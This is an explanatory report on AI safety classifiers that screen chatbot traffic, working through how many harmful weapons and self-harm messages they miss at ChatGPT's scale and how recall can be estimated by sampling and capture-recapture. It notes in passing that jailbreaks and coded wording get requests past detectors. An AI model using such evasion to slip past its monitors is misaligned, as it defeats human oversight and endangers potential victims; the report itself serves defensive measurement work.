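# Harmful events that AI safety classifiers miss at high volume, and how stricter thresholds and cascades reduce them

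## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier, or detector, is a program that reads the messages between a user and an AI model and estimates whether they belong to some category of harm, such as help with weapons or signs of self-harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both run detectors on live traffic. A good detector catches most of what it looks for, but on a service with very heavy traffic, the small share it misses can still be a large number of messages.

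### Why a trained model still needs detectors

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests or to answer them only in safe generalities, and this works most of the time. In biology, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a model that browses the web and runs code, reports that the model alone responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from red-teamers (people who try to break the safeguards) with PhDs relevant to biosafety. It responded safely to 96.9% of a filtered sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic. OpenAI says its other safeguards have to handle the rest. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests (prompts built to get around the safeguards), up from 59% for its predecessor. All of these tests consist of hard cases, so the failure rate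 in ordinary traffic should be far lower, though not zero.

A detector adds a second obstacle, since a prompt that defeats the model's training still has to get past the detector. The detector is also easier to change than the model. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a detector so broad that it blocked almost all biology queries, then spent several weeks rewriting the detector's rules and retraining it while people used the model for other things. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the update cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's testing. According to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise detector would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

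According to Anthropic's developer guidance, a detector's block and the model's own refusal both return the same "refusal" label, and a separate field identifies the detector responsible. A raw count of refusals therefore includes both.

### Where detectors sit

A safety classifier can check the user's message before the model answers, and the answer before the user sees it. Models that use tools need more checks. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI scans user messages, external tool calls and the final output on all traffic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes checks on everything the model reads, including files, web search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag. Image generators can be checked at two points, the prompt and the finished picture, and OpenAI counts a forbidden image as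 caught if the detector at either point catches it.

A detector can also work while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer together with the prompt as each batch of tokens (word fragments) is written. It includes the prompt because an answer full of code words may look harmless without the question that set up the code. Some of the paper's detectors use the numbers that the main model computes internally as it writes, rather than the text, so they need very little extra computation.

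Other detectors run after the model has answered. They can't stop the answer, but they can still help identify the account the request came from. OpenAI lists this "offline detection" as a layer behind refusals and live classifiers.

### What a flag sets off

The mildest result of a flag is a notice. For example, when the self-harm detector on Claude.ai flags a conversation, Anthropic shows a banner with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional.

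Rerouting goes further, because a different model answers. When a biology detector flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to someone with bad intentions. By contrast, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that moves conversations with signs of acute distress to models that the company expects to respond more helpfully.

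Some flags block the request. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, and a block can come before the answer starts or partway through it. On long automated tasks, a flag may pause or stop the work, and OpenAI warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate users whose work has no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

A flag can also apply to a user's account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary in the model itself for users whom OpenAI's systems flag as potentially high-risk. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated systems with expert human reviewers, bans users who try to build a biological threat, and may notify the police in extreme cases. In rare cases of apparent serious self-harm by a teenager, trained reviewers look at the case and OpenAI may notify the parents.

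### From a score to a flag

Most detectors give each event a numerical score and flag the event if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents a free detector that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag. Lowering the threshold makes the screening stricter, so the detector catches more harmful events but also flags more harmless ones.

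The table below is an example with assumed numbers. A service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All messages | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

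Prevalence is the harmful share of all traffic, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it doesn't flag, here 10%. Traffic times prevalence times miss rate gives the expected number of missed events, here 10. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags, here about 1,000 out of 999,900. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 out of about 1,090, or roughly 8%.

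That last number surprises people, since a 0.1% error rate sounds excellent. But there are almost ten thousand harmless messages for every harmful one, so a tiny share of the harmless pile outweighs nearly all of the harmful pile. In a footnote to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company compares this to medical screening: if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. One in 10,000 is also the prevalence in the table. Written out:

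precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Recall and the false-positive rate measure how the detector handles harmful and harmless messages, respectively. Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are in the traffic. If the same assumed detector is run on a test set in which half the messages are harmful, its precision rises from 8% to 99.9%. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on live traffic unless the two have a similar mix of messages.

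Improving precision also does not necessarily reduce misses. If the false-positive rate in the illustrative table fell tenfold, to 0.01%, precision would rise to about 47%, but the detector would still miss the same 10 harmful messages. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The assumed detector classifies about 99.9% of messages correctly, while a program that flags nothing would classify about 99.99% correctly and miss every harmful one.

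Published figures need careful reading for the same reasons. The first detector that screens ChatGPT agent's traffic separates biology from everything else. OpenAI chose a threshold that gave at least 95% recall, and measured 96.0% recall with 73.7% precision. About a quarter of the flags were therefore mistakes, but these do little harm because a flag only sends the content on to a stronger detector. The 96.0% recall is for biology in general, so it is not the share of weapons requests that the system stops. For the stronger detector, which looks for weapons content and risky dual-use help, OpenAI reports 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision on a deliberately difficult set that includes jailbreaks an earlier version had missed.

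Anthropic's headline number is a flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate could hardly exceed 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure misses, because it can be low either when the system raises few false alarms or when it misses harmful traffic. Their evidence on misses comes instead from people who spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system.

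All of these measures also depend on what the developer chooses to detect. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the detector's scope and a false negative as a miss inside it, so the same detector's recall can look high or low depending on where the developer sets the scope. For Fable 5, the scope includes work in virology and toxicology, so a flag on an honest vaccine researcher can count as a correct detection. Anthropic has also blocked a "safety margin" of content that is very likely harmless.

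### Messages, conversations and people

The table counts messages. A service could instead count conversations or people, which would give different percentages. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The two estimates differ in definition as well as unit, since only the second includes implicit signs.

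The ratio between the share of users and the share of messages varies. For suicide, the share of users is three times the share of messages. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, OpenAI reports 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, a ratio of seven. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, it reports 0.15% and 0.03%, a ratio of five. The ratio depends on how many messages people send, how many of those show the signs, and the length of the period measured, so a weekly share of users can't be treated as a yearly share.

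Recall for messages doesn't determine recall for people either. Suppose ten people each sent ten of the 100 harmful messages in the illustrative table, and the detector missed one message from each person. It still flagged every person nine times, so its recall for people is 100%. Now suppose one person sent 90 of the messages, all caught, and ten others sent one each, all missed. Recall for messages is still 90%, but the detector found only one of the eleven people, or about 9%.

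False alarms add up in the same way. At the assumed false-positive rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

Sometimes a harmful event can be recognized only from the whole conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user may intend, but the conversation as a whole can make it clear. A detector that scores one message at a time might flag nothing in such a conversation, and a test that labels one message at a time would not count this as a miss. Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges for training, so the beginning of an answer can count as harmless even when the completed exchange does not.

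Longer conversations are harder for the models too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. Both figures measure the model's answers, not a detector's recall, and the two tests use different criteria. Still, using the single-message figure as the success rate for conversations would greatly overstate how well the model does.

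### Why weapons and self-harm stand apart

Most of what a service forbids does limited damage per event, but a single failure involving weapons or self-harm can contribute to deaths. Developers therefore accept more false alarms in those categories.

The argument for safeguards against weapons misuse is based on how bad the worst outcome could be. Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor develop a biological weapon by providing capabilities the actor could find nowhere else, and it calls the potential harm catastrophic. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the full safeguards as a precaution.

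Few people make such requests, and those who do act deliberately. OpenAI expects that a person would have to probe and use the model persistently for weeks or months before it helped to cause harm. One dangerous user would therefore send many harmful messages, giving the service repeated chances to notice if it connects them. But these messages can be hard to recognize because legitimate research can involve the same steps. Growing a pathogen, for example, is part of making a live vaccine, and Anthropic points out that sophisticated actors exploit this overlap to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

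Messages about self-harm are much more common. OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% implies that about 500 in a million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, five times the number of harmful messages assumed in the table. Most of the people sending these messages presumably aren't trying to evade detection. They may not have decided what they intend, or may only hint at it, and similar words appear in novels and in questions about a friend. Anthropic deliberately designed its self-harm detection to also catch fiction centred on suicide and requests for advice on helping someone else, since people in either situation might want the helpline. Such a broad target would be hard to defend if flagged users were banned, but they are usually just shown a banner, which does little harm if a novelist sees it by mistake.

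The two categories aren't completely distinct. Some users ask outright for methods of suicide, and OpenAI tests its models on long conversations of that kind. But a weapons detector mostly has to find a few people who are hiding what they want, while a self-harm detector has to interpret messages from many people who may not know what they want.

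## How many harmful events go unflagged

At the error rates assumed in the table above, the detector misses 10 harmful messages in a million. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reports that consumer users sent 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025. With that volume and the same assumed rates, the detector would miss about 26,000 harmful messages a day.

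### The formula and its assumptions

Volume times prevalence gives the number of harmful events, and the detector leaves a share of 1 − recall of them unflagged, so:

expected missed events = volume × prevalence × (1 − recall)

"Expected" means the average over many periods with the same traffic and detector. The formula holds even if misses come in bunches, because the expected total is the sum of each event's chance of being a missed harmful event, whether or not the events influence one another. Bunching only changes how far a given day's count strays from the average.

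The volume has to count what the detector screens, in the same unit and over the same period as the prevalence. OpenAI's 0.15%, for example, is a share of weekly users, so it should be multiplied by a weekly user count. Google and Meta publish monthly counts, about a billion each for the Gemini app and Meta AI. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, warns that these monthly counts aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figure. Multiplying a monthly count by a weekly share would also mix the two periods, and Gemini's users may differ from ChatGPT's.

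The prevalence estimate has to cover the same traffic as the detector and use the same definition of harm. Samples often omit some of that traffic. When Chatterji and colleagues classified messages by topic, they left out deleted conversations, banned accounts and users who gave their age as under 18. Those exclusions suit a study of everyday use, and OpenAI's suicide estimates come from a separate analysis. But a service could learn little from such a sample about self-harm among teenagers, or about people it had already banned for asking about weapons.

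Another problem arises if a service estimates prevalence by counting its own correct flags. Those flags are only the harmful events that the detector caught, so the true number is larger, and the misses are:

missed events = correctly flagged events × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

At an assumed recall of 90%, the detector misses one harmful event for every nine it catches. At 80%, it misses one for every four. Putting the flag-based prevalence into the first formula without this correction would understate the misses by 10% at 90% recall, by 20% at 80%, and by half at 50%.

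Recall has to be averaged over the harmful events that actually arrive, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose 90% of harmful messages are plainly worded and the detector catches 99% of them, while the other 10% are in code and it catches half. Overall recall is then 94.1%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, the same detector would score 74.5%. If coded messages rose to 20% of harmful live traffic, recall would drop to 89.2% and the miss rate would nearly double, with no change to the detector.

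### How much traffic ChatGPT has

OpenAI's most recent public count of daily messages seems to be 2,627 million, from June 2025. This is a seven-day average based on an exact count rather than a sample, and it covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not the business, enterprise and education ones. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news report relaying CNBC, reports more than 3 billion messages a day when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users across all its plans, which is consistent with the consumer count.

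In mid-2025, 700 million weekly ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, or roughly 3.75 per weekly user. OpenAI (2025) later reported more than 800 million weekly users at its developer conference that year, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion. The number of messages has presumably grown since mid-2025 as well. If the ratio still held, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.5 billion messages a day.

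The 4.5 billion is an assumption and could be too high or too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, in a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. That would raise the average messages per user over time. But ChatGPT has also added users quickly, and a large number of new users lowers the average.

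These figures exclude the traffic that other companies' software sends to OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). OpenAI put this traffic at 6 billion tokens a minute in 2025 and later at more than 15 billion a minute, or over 21 trillion a day. Token counts don't translate directly into counts of harmful events, because one automated coding task can use as many tokens as hundreds of short chats. There is also no reason to expect API traffic to contain suicidal messages at the rate that ChatGPT does. To count the misses there, someone would have to choose a unit and then measure how common harmful events are in this traffic.

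### Self-harm

For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI has published prevalence estimates, so only the recall has to be assumed. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put this at 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million users at the time. With 1.2 billion users, the same share would be 1.8 million.

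The estimate for messages, which also counts implicit signs, was 0.05%. That is about 1.31 million messages a day at the June 2025 volume, or 2.25 million at the assumed current volume of 4.5 billion.

The table shows how many of these people and messages a detector would fail to flag. All four recall values and the volume in the last column are assumptions.

| Assumed recall | People missed per week, out of 1.8 million | Messages missed per day, out of 1.31 million (June 2025 volume) | Messages missed per day, out of 2.25 million (assumed current volume) |
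|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 360,000 | about 263,000 | 450,000 |
| 90% | 180,000 | about 131,000 | 225,000 |
| 99% | 18,000 | about 13,100 | 22,500 |
| 99.9% | 1,800 | about 1,310 | 2,250 |

In the column for people, recall means the share of people the detector flags at least once in the week. The detector's recall for messages would usually be different, so a row doesn't describe a single real system. The message columns also assume that OpenAI's 0.05% refers to messages users send, because those are the messages Chatterji and colleagues count.

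A miss here means only that the detector did not flag the event. The model may still have responded well to the warning signs. A later section covers how often a miss leads to harm.

The prevalence may also have changed since 2025. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as it refined its definitions and methods and as its users' behaviour changed, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare. The numbers in the column for people are proportional to the prevalence, so they would all fall by a third if the true share of users were 0.10%, and double if it were 0.30%.

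The share of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts can change even when nobody's mental health does. According to Chatterji and colleagues, messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer ChatGPT traffic in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Suppose signs of suicidal thoughts appear only in non-work messages, and at a constant rate. Their share of all messages would then have risen by about 38% that year, solely because people were using ChatGPT proportionally more for things other than work.

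OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of distress, so adding its categories together counts some people more than once. The 0.15% for suicidal planning, 0.15% for heightened emotional attachment and 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania sum to 0.37%, or about 4.4 million of 1.2 billion users, which is the most the total could be. The least is 1.8 million, if the two larger groups were the same people and included everyone in the smallest. Detectors for different categories can therefore miss the same person, and adding up their misses would count that person more than once.

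### A rare weapons category

For weapons, the prevalence has to be assumed, as well as the recall values in the table. The assumed rate is one harmful request for help with a weapon per 10 million messages, which is 5,000 times lower than OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal thoughts. At the June 2025 volume, this would still mean about 263 harmful messages a day, or 96,000 a year.

| Assumed recall | Weapons messages missed per day | Weapons messages missed per year |
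|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 53 | about 19,200 |
| 90% | about 26 | about 9,600 |
| 99% | about 2.6 | about 960 |
| 99.9% | about 0.26 | about 96 |

So even a category that most people would call extremely rare produces some misses every year at all four levels of recall. The exact numbers are very uncertain because the prevalence could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If it were one in 100 million, a detector with 99% recall would still miss about 96 messages a year, instead of 960. That difference would matter a lot to anyone running the service.

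Most of these messages would not come from someone capable of building a weapon. The formula counts each message as one event regardless of who sent it, so an idle question from a teenager counts the same as a request from a trained chemist.

### What higher recall gains

Raising recall by nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, eliminates nine in every ten misses, because the miss rate falls from 10% to 1%. In the self-harm table, the number of messages missed per day at the June 2025 volume falls from about 131,000 to about 13,100. A further gain of 0.9 points, to 99.9%, cuts the number tenfold again.

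The miss rate is usually a better guide than recall when comparing two good detectors. Each extra percentage point of recall catches the same number of additional events, here about 13,100 messages a day, but the share of misses it removes depends on the starting point. Raising recall from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of the misses, while raising it from 98% to 99% removes half.

Each tenfold cut in missed messages catches fewer additional messages than the last. Raising recall from 90% to 99% catches about 118,000 more self-harm messages a day, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% catches only about 11,800 more. If both improvements cost the same, a service that mainly offers people a helpline might reasonably spend the money for the second on something else. In the weapons example, the second improvement catches only about 860 more messages a year, but catching even one of them might be important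 enough to justify the cost.

### What growth does to the count

A detector with constant recall will miss more events as the service grows. ChatGPT went from 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion between the two developer conferences. If prevalence stayed at 0.15% and the detector caught 90% of affected people, the number of people missed each week would have risen from 120,000 to 180,000.

To hold the count at 120,000, the miss rate would have to fall by a third, from 10% to about 6.7%, which means recall of about 93.3%. The same fraction applies wherever the detector starts. One with 99% recall would need about 99.33%. In general:

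new miss rate = old miss rate × (old volume ÷ new volume)

if the prevalence stays the same.

Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI*, an interview with ChatGPT's consumer product lead Adam Fry, that ChatGPT gained its most recent 200 million users in about 60 days. Keeping the number of missed harmful events constant over those two months would have required cutting the miss rate by a sixth.

Consumer messages rose nearly sixfold in a year, from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million a day in June 2025. If a detector had a 10% miss rate at the start of that year, it would have had to reduce that rate to about 1.7% by the end to keep the number of missed messages the same.

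For self-harm, there is a fair argument against aiming to keep the number of missed events constant as a service grows. If recall is unchanged, someone in distress has the same chance of being noticed on a service with 1.2 billion users as on one with 800 million, and the larger service also notices 50% more people. For weapons, the potential victims are mostly not users of the service. Steady recall doesn't help them if more people get dangerous help, so the absolute count is the better measure for them.

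### How close to perfect a detector would need to be

It is easy to work backwards from a target. If a service receives H harmful events and wants to expect no more than one miss, it needs:

recall ≥ 1 − 1/H

A classifier would need 99.9999% recall to miss an average of one in a million harmful events. At the June 2025 message volume and OpenAI's estimated prevalence, ChatGPT would receive a million messages with signs of suicidal thoughts in about 18 hours. At the assumed prevalence of harmful weapons messages, a million would take more than ten years to arrive, so missing an average of one a year would require recall of about 99.999%.

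A target of one expected miss per period is also weaker than it sounds, because a service that meets it can still expect to miss at least one harmful event in more than half of all periods. Some periods may have no misses, while others have two or three.

### The chance of at least one miss

When the expected number of misses is in the thousands, at least one miss is almost certain. Whether there will be any is worth asking for rare categories, short periods and small services, where the expected number may be small.

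Each of N messages has a tiny chance of being a missed harmful message, equal to the prevalence times the miss rate. Call this chance q. If the messages are independent of one another, the chance that none of them is a missed harmful message is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times. For very small q this is almost exactly exp(−N × q), where exp is the exponential function. And N × q is the expected number of misses from the first formula. So:

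chance of at least one miss = 1 − exp(−expected misses)

This comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

| Expected misses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

When the expected number of misses is small, the chance of at least one miss is about equal to that number. Once the expected number reaches three, at least one miss is fairly certain. Keeping the chance below 5% requires an expected number of about 0.05, so with a million harmful events, recall would need to be roughly 99.999995%.

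At the prevalence assumed in the weapons example and ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, a detector would have about a 93% chance of missing at least one message on any given day if its recall is 99%. At 99.9% recall, the chance falls to 23% for a day, but it is 84% for a week and practically 100% for a year. The chance of a miss depends as much on the length of the period as on the quality of the detector, so a claim that a detector will "probably" miss nothing means little unless it states the period.

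Suppose a smaller service receives a million messages a day, with the same assumed prevalence of one in 10 million. It would see a harmful weapons message about once every ten days. With 90% recall, it would expect 3.65 misses a year and have a 97% chance of at least one. With 99% recall, that chance would be about 31%, and with 99.9%, under 4%. This service could realistically hope for a year without a miss, but a service of ChatGPT's size could not with the same detector.

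### Why real counts vary more

Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation of the daily count, its typical distance from the average, is the square root of the expected number. With about 131,000 expected misses a day, that is only about 360, or 0.3%. A real service is unlikely to be so steady. Traffic alone changes more than that between a weekday and a weekend, and the model's main assumption, that misses are independent, fails in several ways.

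Harmful messages come in clusters because people send more than one. In July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. Applied to those totals, the percentages OpenAI published three months later would imply about 9 million messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and about 1 million people with explicit signs of planning or intent, or roughly nine messages per person. The true average is probably lower, because the 9 million messages include some with only implicit signs, from people not counted in the 1 million, but the figures still suggest that many of the messages come from the same people.

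Misses also cluster because a detector tends to repeat its mistakes. If it fails to recognize one person's way of hinting at suicide, it may well miss that person's next five messages too. If someone finds a wording that gets a weapons request past the detector and posts it online, hundreds of others can use it the same afternoon.

In the weapons case, an assumed recall of 99% gives an expected number of about 2.6 misses a day. If misses always came in groups of ten, the average would stay at 2.6, but there would be only about one group every four days. The chance of at least one miss on a given day would fall from 93% to 23%, while the standard deviation of the daily count would rise from 1.6 to 5.1. Clustering therefore makes days without misses more common but bad days much worse. It also makes a few days with no observed misses weaker evidence of a low miss rate than the Poisson model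 would suggest. Clustering can also make a particular person harder to catch, because several messages may give the detector less than several independent chances, as a later section discusses.

Recall can also change from day to day. Suppose the same assumed detector catches 99% of weapons messages on 19 days out of 20, but on the twentieth a new jailbreak circulates and recall falls to 80%. The detector misses between two and three messages on an ordinary day and about 53 on the bad day. The average is about 5.1 misses a day, with a standard deviation of about 11, nearly five times what the Poisson model would give for that average. The bad day accounts for slightly more than half of all misses, so a developer that measured recall on an ordinary day would predict only about half the misses that actually occur.

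## How recall is estimated when harmful events are rare

The recall values in the tables above are assumptions, and even an operator with full access to its own traffic would struggle to measure recall. Its reviewers mostly read what the detector flagged. They can mark each flag as right or wrong, which gives the precision. But recall also depends on the harmful events that the detector didn't flag, and usually nobody reads those.

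Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a crude filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments that people had already labelled. The filter caught only about a third of the 100,000 toxic comments. Without the existing labels, a reviewer checking the removed comments would have found that 58% of them were toxic, but would have learned nothing about the 67,000 toxic comments the filter missed.

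Social media platforms get reports from users who see harmful content that the filter missed. Usually only the user sees a conversation with an AI model, and a user who has just received help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

### Sampling unflagged traffic

The direct solution is to draw a random sample of unflagged events, have people label them, and scale up the result:

missed events = number of unflagged events × harmful share of the sample

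recall = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + missed events)

Reviewers would have to measure the harmful share of unflagged traffic, which is much smaller than the miss rate. In the illustrative table, the detector missed 10% of the harmful messages, but those 10 messages made up only about 0.001% of the messages it left unflagged.

Suppose they label 30,000 unflagged messages and find nothing harmful. By the Poisson formula above, the chance that n random messages include no harmful one is about exp(−n × p), where p is the true harmful share. That chance falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So if the share were above 3/n, the sample would include at least one harmful message more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper limit on the share at 95% confidence.

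For 30,000 messages, the limit is one in 10,000. The table applies this limit to an assumed 2.5 billion unflagged messages, roughly a day of consumer ChatGPT traffic in mid-2025.

| Messages labelled, none harmful | Upper limit on the harmful share | Upper limit on misses in 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 2,500 |
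| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 250 |

At an assumed 30 seconds per message, labelling 30 million messages would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 people working full-time for a year. Even that might reveal little about recall for weapons requests, because at the prevalence assumed earlier, one in 10 million, 2.5 billion messages would contain only about 250 harmful ones. An upper limit of 250 misses would be compatible with any recall from 0% to 100%.

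If the sample contains some misses, the operator can estimate their total number instead of only setting an upper limit on it. Wei and colleagues calculated that estimating a share of one in 1,000 to within 20%, at 95% confidence, requires about 96,000 labels on randomly sampled items. Estimating it to within 10% requires four times as many. For rare events, the number of labels needed to get within 20% is roughly 96 divided by the share.

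If we use OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts and assume a recall of 90%, about one unflagged message in 20,000 would be a miss. Estimating recall would then take 1.9 million labels, which is expensive but possible for a large company. For weapons, at the assumed prevalence and the same recall, it would take 9.6 billion labels, more than all the messages consumers sent ChatGPT in three days of June 2025.

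Small samples also tend to inflate estimates of recall. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), which treats the same problem in document searches, gives an example in which the usual estimate is strongly biased upward. If the sample of unflagged items happens to contain no misses, estimated recall is exactly 100%. Suppose a detector catches 90 harmful messages and misses 90, so its true recall is 50%, and a small sample is equally likely to give an estimate of 0 misses or 180. The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but estimated recall is 100% half the time and 33% the other half, for an average of 67%.

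Sampling unflagged traffic for review also has practical obstacles. When the danger is visible only across a whole conversation, reviewers have to read the whole conversation. They would be reading the private messages of people no detector had flagged. Where OpenAI has promised a customer zero data retention, it presumably has no stored traffic to sample.

### Sampling where misses are likely

An operator can save labels by looking harder in the traffic most likely to contain misses. In stratified sampling, a program gives every unflagged event a score and sorts the events into bins by score. Reviewers then label a random sample from each bin, and the operator weights each bin's result by its size:

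harmful share = sum over all bins of (bin's share of unflagged traffic × harmful share of its sample)

The weights correct for sampling some bins more heavily than others, and people still decide what counts as harmful. If the program scores badly, it therefore wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate.

The most efficient plan is to label events in each bin in proportion to the bin's size times the standard deviation of its labels. A bin in which nearly everything is harmless needs fewer labels than an equally large bin that mixes harmful and harmless events. Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, so Wei and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot sample from every bin. They also recommend making all bins hold the same number of events.

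In their tests on toxic comments, the best settings cut the labels needed by up to half, and the worst did no better than random sampling. They then looked for personal attacks that moderators had left up in six Reddit forums, where the method would save between 15% and 42% of the labels. The moderators' recall was at most about 84% in a legal advice forum and about 10% in a politics forum. These are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every comment the moderators removed was a personal attack.

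Personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments in those forums, far more than weapons requests are likely to make up on an AI service. When events are rarer, the number of labels saved depends heavily on the scores. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) likewise finds that choosing items to label by their scores gives a narrower interval for the same number of labels.

Suppose that, out of 100 million unflagged messages, the million with the highest scores contain 1,000 misses and the other 99 million contain 99. Random sampling would need about 8.7 million labels to estimate the total to within 20%. Stratified sampling, which samples the two groups separately, would need far fewer. With 96,000 labels, the operator could estimate the 1,000 misses in the high-scoring group to within 200. Another 300,000 labels in the low-scoring group would probably turn up no misses, which would put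 the upper bound for that group at about 990. With fewer than 400,000 labels, the operator could conclude that the total is probably between 800 and 2,200.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring bin. A weapons request worded cleverly enough to get past the detector may also get a low score from the scoring program, which would put it in the bin where reviewers are least likely to find it.

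### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two detectors that screen the same traffic.

Suppose detector A correctly flags 90 harmful messages, detector B correctly flags 80, and 72 messages are in both groups. A caught 72 of the 80 messages that B found, or 90%. If B's finds are typical of all harmful messages, A's recall is 90%, and there were 100 harmful messages in total. Together the detectors found 98, so two got past both. The general formula is:

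total harmful events = (A's correct flags × B's correct flags) ÷ correct flags they share

These numbers are all assumed, but the method is attractive because reviewers read only flagged messages, which takes a tiny fraction of the work that random sampling requires.

The formula requires the detectors' errors to be independent. If the same traffic also contained another 100 harmful messages written in a code that neither detector recognizes, the three counts would still be 90, 80 and 72, exactly as they would be without those messages. The formula would still give a total of 100, but the true total would be 200 and A's true recall would be 45%.

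Detectors trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same events, so the method will usually overstate recall. OpenAI trains its model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Separate training should help, but it can't guarantee that their errors are independent. An investigator working from outside tips might be a better choice for B than another program, because the tips don't depend on how a message is worded.

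B also has to screen all the traffic. The second stage of a cascade can't serve as B when A is the first stage, because it receives only what A passed on, so A would appear to have caught everything B found.

Small counts make the estimate unstable even when the errors are independent. If A finds nine weapons requests, B finds eight, and three of these are the same, the formula gives a total of 24. If four were the same, the total would be 18.

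### Correcting a measured prevalence

If an operator knew the prevalence of harmful events, it could calculate recall by dividing its correct flags by the total number of harmful events. One cheap way to measure prevalence is to have a strong AI model label a large random sample of all traffic, but the operator then has to correct for the model's labelling mistakes.

The share of the sample that the model flags is a mixture of real and false positives:

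flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a paper from 1978:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Recall and the false-positive rate here belong to the labelling model, and the operator has to measure them on examples with known labels.

Suppose the labelling model has the rates assumed in this report's first table, 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, and it flags 0.109% of the sample. The formula then gives the correct prevalence, 0.01%. If the operator believed the false-positive rate was 0.09%, the estimate would be 0.021%, about twice the true value. If the operator believed it was 0.11%, the estimate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible for a prevalence.

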